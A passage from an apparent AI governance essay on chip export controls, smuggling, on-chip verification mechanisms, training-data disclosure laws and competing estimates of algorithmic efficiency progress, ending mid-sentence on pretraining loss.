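The tightening, which took effect on 19 November, deals with renting. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres if they passed sanctions checks (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres, fabs and exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners (Johnson,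 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because the Commerce Department thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from those countries.

"Significant" is defined as 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several that work as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At a third of their maximum speed, these could repeat the pretraining of Olmo 3's larger model in about seven weeks, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than twelve years. The rule therefore allows the training of quite capable models while making the largest impractical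 to train, but this holds only for the training methods of the day.

The same rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights, the file of parameters that makes up a trained model. This leaves American export policy relying even more heavily on hardware controls. Morrison Foerster reports that the government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied countries, so the withdrawal is not evidence that controls on weights had failed.

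### Smuggled, stored and scattered chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch used two methods. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000, and scaled that total up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one probably handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

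That agreement is encouraging but looser than it seems. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the diverted chips, and most of the allegations have not led to a verdict. The researchers had to guess what share of diversion is detected, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. They acknowledge that averaging the two methods also raised the median and narrowed the range. Still, other evidence also suggests that chips are being diverted to China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) concluded in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

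These figures suggest that export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive for their targets but don't fully cut off their supply. The smuggled stock is a fast-shrinking share of the world's compute, and Broadcom's TPU shipments in a single quarter were three times as large. But that share may be the wrong measure for a rule against training dangerous models, because one-twentieth of the smuggled chips, gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half months.

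Barnett points out that a state that expects an international ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that states may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Even a state that had declared every chip would have to convince its rivals that it wasn't hiding any. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. This is an argument for registering chips early, because once hardware has spread widely, reversing that may be practically impossible.

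Compute is also harder to see when it is spread across several sites. Training has traditionally needed one large cluster, because the chips constantly exchange results and ordinary internet connections are slow. Newer methods need less communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at normal internet speeds. The largest of these is less than a third the size of the larger Olmo 3 model and well short of the frontier. If these methods keep improving, a regulator could extend monitoring to smaller clusters or cap the memory of unmonitored ones, but smaller clusters are more numerous, and finding them would require a more intrusive search.

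### Controls inside the chip

Some of these gaps would close if chips could report their own location or workload. Ansari classes such mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The deployable ones are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, on-site inspection and export licences, while those an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

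Checking a chip's location is considered a near-term measure. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within about 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

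The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act, which would oblige exporters to provide some way of detecting the diversion of advanced chips. This could be location signals, inspections or statements from the company. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of that association, told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster and the industry both have an interest in how feasible the rule appears, but Ansari's independent rating is closer to Foster's account.

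In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

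Metering a chip's calculations is further off. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, these counters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. If new capacity kept doubling every nine months, as it has recently, today's unmetered chips would by then be a tiny share of the total, though better algorithms would have made each of them more useful.

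Remote off-switches need similar research. In one design, when a chip's licence expires, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance until a regulator renews the licence. Ansari thinks the political objection to remote shutdown is more serious than the technical one, because few countries would want to buy computers that a foreign government can switch off.

This hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. Ansari suggests applying the standard used in nuclear inspections, that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find. That seems a reasonable goal for a treaty between states that can respond to a violation, but less useful against a group that needs to succeed only once.

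### Data under the same tests

Data is as easy to copy as an algorithm, but a developer that wants trillions of tokens has to get them from other people, who sometimes notice.

Developers collect text from the web with crawlers, programs that request one page after another. Site owners can see these requests in their server logs, often with the crawler's name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI or ClaudeBot for Anthropic. The logs show who fetched a page but not whether it was used to train a model. Developers can also download a ready-made collection, such as the archive that the non-profit Common Crawl publishes, without visiting the original sites.

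Data licences leave financial records. Before selling shares to the public in 2024, Reddit told investors that it had signed data licensing deals worth $203 million in total. Lawsuits can reveal more, because courts can make companies hand over internal records. In a case brought by authors, a federal judge found in 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, years before the public learned of it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but did not have to destroy any models. In general, deleting a dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

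Text is easy to count in tokens, but the count is a poor measure of how much a model learns from it. A trillion tokens of duplicated web pages count the same as a trillion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics. For reinforcement learning, even the unit is unclear. A developer could count tasks, attempts or the tokens in those attempts, and the totals would differ enormously.

Whether anyone can withhold data depends almost entirely on whether it is already public. No government can realistically keep published web text from a developer. Three kinds of data are much more exclusive. Companies with popular products record what users ask and how they react to the answers, and Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. Companies also pay experts such as doctors and programmers to write tasks and model solutions. And they build or buy reinforcement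 learning environments, which are software in which a model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and another program scores the result.

The owner can keep all of this on its own servers, so it is about as excludable as a trade secret. Rivals may still recover part of the value by training on the finished model's outputs. Exclusive data also matters more as reinforcement learning grows, so data may be getting somewhat easier to withhold while compute gets harder to count. But it is the company that can withhold the data, and a government would first have to find out that it exists.

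Controlling data may be most useful in narrow fields where a dangerous capability depends on specialised examples. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. They did this voluntarily, and the sequences remain in public databases where another developer can find them. Withholding data would be more effective for laboratory results that nobody has published yet.

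Hardware could eventually help here too. Ansari describes chip designs that record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the data used in a training run. An inspector could then check a developer's statement about its data without seeing the data. These designs are also at the research stage, and until they work, regulators depend on what developers disclose.

### What developers must disclose about training data

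The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets, the names of the provider's crawlers and when they ran, and the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies). Providers must state whether they used licensed data, data from their own users and synthetic data, but do not have to itemise private datasets. They report amounts in wide bands, one of which, for text, runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can ask for more in confidence, including the number of data points, how the provider selected them, and the training compute.

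California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. Developers must post on their websites a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data and the approximate number of data points. They must also state when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed any of it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data. The law exempts systems built solely for security, operating aircraft or national security. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

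Both laws are more useful to copyright holders and consumers than to anyone judging how capable a model is. A regulator learns from them what sort of data a developer used, usually after training is over, and neither law limits the amount or requires permission. A summary that mentions "synthetic data" and "licensed data" may cover the best reinforcement learning environments in the industry or low-quality machine-written text.

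The scores below use the three-step scale of Sastry and colleagues, but some of their ratings are split because compute and data each vary a lot within a single property.

| Property | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High for fabs and large data centres, which are physically conspicuous. Medium for smuggled or scattered chips, which leave only partial traces in customs records and markets. | Low to medium. Crawling, licences and lawsuits leave traces, but these often surface late and rarely show what went into a model. |
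| Quantifiability | High for a cluster's capacity or a single pretraining run. Medium for a whole model, because of reinforcement learning, synthetic data and reused models. | Medium. Tokens are countable, but their value varies widely, and reinforcement learning data has no agreed unit. |
| Excludability | Medium to high. Suppliers and governments can refuse sales and cloud access, but smuggling continues and remote off-switches are not ready. | Low for public text, which anyone can copy. Medium to high for user records, expert-written tasks and environments, though mainly for the companies that own them. |
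| Supply concentration | High. One firm makes the most advanced lithography machines, and a few make the chips and memory. | Low for web text, which has millions of sources. Medium for user data, which collects at the companies with the most popular products. |

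## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and why the estimates disagree

If researchers could express algorithmic progress as a single yearly rate, regulators could adjust a compute rule to account for it, much as governments raise pensions with inflation. Sastry and colleagues rated algorithms "medium" for quantifiability. Researchers have published many such rates since 2020, but their central estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

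### The first estimates, 2020 to 2024

The earliest estimates cover models that are now obsolete, but later researchers mostly still use the same two methods. Hernandez and Brown used the simpler one in 2020. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as a fixed target and retrained 15 later open-source models to see how much compute they needed to reach it. By 2019, reaching it took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. A halving time of h months means efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so 16 months is 1.7-fold a year, 8 months is 2.8-fold and 2 months is 64-fold.

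Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model instead of a fixed target. They collected the accuracy, training compute, amount of data and date of more than a hundred image classifiers. In their model, accuracy depends on one term for data and one for compute, and the compute term is:

0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute relative to AlexNet's)

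In the model, two classifiers with the same compute, built a year apart, differ by 0.159. To get the same difference from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03, so a year of better methods is equivalent to using 2.8 times as much compute. The paper's headline estimate, which averages over many resampled versions of the dataset, is slightly slower, with the required compute halving every 9 months, or falling 2.5-fold a year. Its 95% interval is wide, from 1.4-fold to 10-fold.

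The equation assumes a steady rate of improvement, but Erdil and Besiroglu warn readers not to conclude that the real pace was constant. Fitting it also requires data from developers who increased their compute at different rates. If every developer had doubled its compute on the same schedule, the results wouldn't show whether accuracy rose because of more compute or newer methods. Real developers have come close to doing this, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

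The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses their estimate as an input, reports it as a halving of required pretraining compute every 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives policymakers much the same range, 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

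Ho has since sharply criticised the estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the same study, recalculated with updated data. Ho also notes that the 2024 model assumes every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the best methods also buy the most compute, the model attributes gains from those methods to compute, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the best methods belong to developers with little compute, who have the most reason to economise. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the published one.

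### The choice of target

Any estimate also depends on which capability the researcher tracks. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times for five levels of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test. The last column converts the halving times into yearly factors.

| Accuracy | Halving time (months) | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
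| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

The 250,000-fold gain in image classifiers' efficiency in one year is implausible, and it results from setting the target at 88% accuracy. That was at the very edge of what was possible, since the best classifiers of the time reached about 87% without extra training data. Early methods might not have reached 88% with any realistic amount of compute, so the first method that does reach it appears to save an almost unlimited amount. An easy target makes progress look slower. An old method can match AlexNet's accuracy of about 63% with a bit more compute, so better methods appear to save less. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is one reason why Hernandez and Brown's estimate of progress is lower than their own.

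This is awkward for governance because regulators worry mostly about capabilities that models have only just reached or haven't reached yet, which belong at the unstable end of the table.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

The 2024 language-model estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

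They started with ablations, which test how much each part of a system matters by removing or replacing it. They took a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters with modern components, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest effect came from the method of normalising the model's internal numbers, where the older version needed 1.87 times as much compute. The model needed 1.67 times as much with an older optimiser instead of AdamW, 1.44 times as much with an older alternative to rotary embeddings, and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, a small calculation inside each layer. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%.

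Multiplying such gains overstates the total. For four of the newer components the product was 3.55, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing one component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might well run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Ablations therefore tend to overstate how much each component contributes.

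Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the earlier design to the transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this small scale. They then included estimates from other papers for mixture of experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold), which brought the total to about 76-fold, 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Before the transformer, the usual design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million. They fitted the same kind of curve that Reflection AI used for Beam, where L is loss and C is training compute:

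Transformer: L = 86.2 × C^(−0.093) + 1.9

LSTM: L = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) + 1.9

The transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so its loss falls faster as compute grows and its advantage widens. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor of 1.9, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The curves imply a gain of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. The four newer transformer components and the optimiser hardly changed the exponent, so their gains should stay about the same size at any scale.

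The Chinchilla rule also yields larger gains at larger scales. By the paper's formula, switching to it from the older Kaplan recipe improves efficiency 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7-fold at 10^23.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, they compared shares on a logarithmic scale, where a 10-fold gain counts as half of a 100-fold gain.

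| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is equivalent to efficiency improving about 2.1-fold a year. It still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to some mixture of better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions and error in their own exponents.

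That last possibility is serious. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and Ho notes in an Epoch AI post that the LSTM runs stopped short of 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to match the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP. A better-tuned LSTM might also have performed better, since researchers have spent years tuning transformers and much less time learning how to scale LSTMs. The total of 3,360 is therefore only a rough guide. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust, because it held in every variation the team tried.

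### What scale dependence means for small developers

By the same calculation, the gain since 2012 at 10^16 FLOP is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. This is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would produce in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets far more than those with small ones.

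This scale dependence offers little reassurance. A single H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute, so no serious developer is limited to that little compute. Running at a third of its maximum speed for a year, the same chip performs about 10^22 FLOP, close to the scale at which the paper finds the full gain of several thousand-fold. Almost anyone can now afford enough compute to benefit from the transformer. Scale dependence protects against small developers only if the next important methods need more compute than those developers have, and experiments on LSTMs cannot show whether they will.

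The finding also means that measured efficiency can rise every year even if nobody invents a better algorithm. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, that advantage also grows every year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The series' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2-fold.

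*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimates to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while training compute keeps growing, so that capabilities level off if compute does. The paper regards scale dependence as conclusively shown, which seems too strong for a result that relies on such a long extrapolation. It also mentions that researchers might get around a lasting limit on compute by looking for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

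Some evidence suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation. Ho observes that models improved in the year before the post without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

### Catch-up progress

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) separates two quantities that people call "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in efficiency at the highest capability yet reached.

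Catch-up may well be faster than frontier progress. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. Catch-up is also easier to measure, because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers need to know how much compute a developer would have needed to build today's best model with last year's methods. Nobody can observe that, so they have to estimate it by extrapolating from smaller models.

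Scher measured catch-up between March 2023 and September 2025 using the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of scores on the index, Scher found the models that had set a new record for the least training compute used to reach that score, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year in an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data.

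The lines for individual scores vary widely. At a score of 45, required compute appears to fall about 30,000-fold a year. At a score of 50, it appears to fall only 2.1-fold, based on two models released five weeks apart. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and probably needed far less. The difference clearly didn't come from a huge algorithmic advance made in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, another suspected outlier, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

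Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it uses more compute each time someone runs it, which offsets part of the saving in training.

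Readers raised this point about reasoning models, along with similar ones. Newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and test questions gradually leak into training data, both of which make progress look faster than it is. Scher's overall estimate is lower than the headline figure, at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. One reader called the method unreliable but agreed to make a forecast, which was fairly close to Scher's. The reader expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall 12.7-fold in a year, while Scher had forecast 20-fold.

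### Progress at the frontier

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, came closer to measuring the frontier. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, which makes long comparisons difficult. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

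capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods and data, and k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute. To find k, they needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so training compute for a given capability fell roughly 6-fold a year.

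That result is only as reliable as the estimate of k. The first Llama family alone gives 5-fold a year, Llama 2 gives 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty included, the three together span 1-fold to 50-fold a year. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They also assume that k is constant, which rules out scale-dependent gains like those Gundlach and colleagues found.

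They excluded models known to be distilled. Scher objects that this makes no sense, because anyone trying to catch up will use existing models if they can. The objection is right for catch-up progress, but the exclusion is reasonable for progress at the frontier, because nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to compute. Over the period it covers, frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It also reports that the compute needed for a given capability differs by as much as 61-fold between developers. A gap that large is a problem for any estimate that assumes all developers are equally efficient.

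Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI post is that software improves about 10-fold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho adds that the number might be different on another day. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, which is strange because the two designs aren't that different.

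Better data, especially synthetic data and distillation, may explain a large part of this. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. That is more than a thirtyfold reduction, but only if the compute used to train the original model is excluded. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve therefore depend on what counts toward a model's training total, which regulators already have to decide when they count FLOP.

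### Falling prices

Companies publish prices far more readily than they disclose training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Hans Gundlach, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers looked only at models with openly available parameters and divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold, which left an algorithmic gain of roughly 3-fold a year.

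This is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares both estimates with a guess of 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He gets halving times of 8 and 7½ months for the estimates and 6 months for Amodei's guess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also treats the match between training and inference as real agreement. The match may be partly luck, since training and running costs can move in opposite directions, as they do when developers train a small model far beyond the Chinchilla ratio.

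The most recent estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. Across all five benchmarks, prices have fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same result as 47% a quarter since 2023. (After four quarters, 0.53^4, or about 8%, of the original price remains.)

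The rate of decline varied widely around the 13-fold average. Prices fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. They also fell much faster for new capabilities, by 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive, in which case some of the early fall doesn't reflect greater efficiency. One reader added that AI companies lose money and investors subsidise their prices, which could also exaggerate the trend.

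### The estimates side by side

The results below are yearly factors, some of them converted from halving times or totals.

| Source | Quantity | Method | Period | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | Retraining 15 later models | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for a given image-classification accuracy | Statistical model | 2012 to about 2022 | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) |
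| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given language-model performance | Statistical model of 231 models | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given loss, relative to LSTMs | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold at typical 2023 compute; 1.3-fold at 10^16 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability, among leading models | Combined benchmarks and three Llama families | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
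| Scher | Least training compute for a given benchmark score (catch-up) | Lines through record-setting models | 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (weighted mean) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Training compute for a given capability, all stages | Judgement after a literature review | As of 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark score | Price trends, then adjusted for hardware and competition | Up to 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold; about 3-fold after adjustment |
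| Roodman and Bye | Price of a given benchmark score | Cheapest model on five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |

### Different definitions and thin data

Many of these figures can be true at once because they measure different things, so more data would not bring them closer together. Pretraining efficiency could have improved 2.7-fold a year up to 2023 and catch-up, helped by distillation and reasoning, 16-fold a year since then. A 13-fold fall in prices is compatible with a 3-fold improvement in algorithms, because chips also got cheaper and profit margins may have shrunk. The two results from Gundlach and colleagues come from the same experiments and differ only in the amount of compute.

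The wide intervals within each estimate mostly reflect a shortage of data. The frontier estimate relies on twelve Llama models, and some of Scher's lines rely on two or three models. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, and hardly any public data exists on the compute they use after pretraining, where much of the recent progress has taken place. A regulator that collected these figures confidentially could produce more precise estimates than any of these researchers.

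Even with full disclosure, the effects of compute and methods would be hard to separate because both have improved together. The direct way to separate them is to train old designs at modern scale, or modern designs without their newest parts, and compare the results. Ho would like to see such experiments run with much more compute than Gundlach and colleagues had. They would be expensive, and a company gains little by spending a large training budget on a model it expects to be bad.

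### Why a regulator cannot adopt one rate

Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Over three years, that compounds to 27-fold at the low end and 216,000-fold at the high end. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP to train today, the requirement after three years would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the low rate, which is more than Olmo 3 took, and about 5 × 10^20 FLOP at the high rate, which one H100 could perform in less than three weeks. These outcomes are so far apart that no single rule would be sensible for both.

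The right rate depends on the purpose of the rule, so choosing a number in the middle would not help much. To keep an existing capability from spreading, a regulator needs the catch-up rate with distillation included, since people who are catching up will use any shortcut available. To predict when the leading companies will reach a new capability, it needs the frontier rate and a forecast of their compute. Once a model is on sale, the more urgent question may be how many people can afford to *use* a capability, which the regulator can estimate from prices.

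The rate also depends on the capability. Erdil and Besiroglu found an enormous difference in the rate between 84% and 88% accuracy on a single test, and in the price data, the decline slows sharply within two years of a capability's first appearance. A regulator worried about AI helping someone design a pathogen can't assume that this ability gets cheaper at the same rate as a given score on a science exam. Ho warns that benchmark trends may overstate progress on things that are harder to measure.

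A "medium" rating seems fair for the effect of a single change under fixed conditions, which a competent team can measure fairly well. The same rating seems generous for the yearly rate of improvement, because careful researchers, often working from the same public databases, get central estimates that differ tenfold.

Catch-up on a named capability is the exception, because a regulator can measure it directly. It could choose a few dangerous capabilities, test new models for them, record the least training compute used so far to reach each one, and revise its rules as that figure falls. This would avoid writing a predicted rate into law. But the figure would always be out of date, because it changes only after someone has trained a model with less compute and the regulator has found out about it.

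## Whether outsiders can see an algorithmic gain

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, a larger model, and Chinchilla performed better. Anyone monitoring the data centres from outside would have seen roughly the same chip activity and electricity use for both. The gain came from the choice of parameter count and number of training tokens, neither of which can be read from a meter. Sastry and colleagues rate the detectability of algorithms as "low", and this example supports that rating.

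### From the experiment to the finished model

A new method is usually a small change, such as a few lines of code or a different learning rate, and researchers try it first on small models. Reflection AI, for instance, tested changes to Beam on models of about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Training the smallest of these at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter would take about 10^19 FLOP, or nine hours on a single H100 running at a third of its maximum speed. The largest would take about 14 hours on 256 H100s at that speed.

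A leading developer may run thousands of experiments, most of which presumably lead nowhere. Software that recognises AI training by its power draw and network traffic might detect them all. But a run that tests a breakthrough looks much the same as one that tests a failed idea, so only people who can see the results can tell them apart.

Outsiders tend to meet a new method in a finished product, where its effect is mixed with the effects of more chips and better data. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Outsiders could measure this large gain only after OpenAI had put the models on sale.

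The delay can be long. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Meanwhile, outsiders were debating whether pretraining had stopped improving. When OpenAI finally published its own measurements, Raschka (2026) welcomed them in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining had not stopped improving.

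### Two companies publish their loss

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to pace the frontier, meaning to deliberately delay developing systems of a given capability. The German site KIberblick, in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), noted that this left open the obvious question of how to measure the pace. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that developers should use pretraining loss as a common measure, and published OpenAI's own figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 recipe that Chinchilla corrected, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why he would not base a limit on loss alone.

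To measure loss, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training. For each token, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages over all N tokens:

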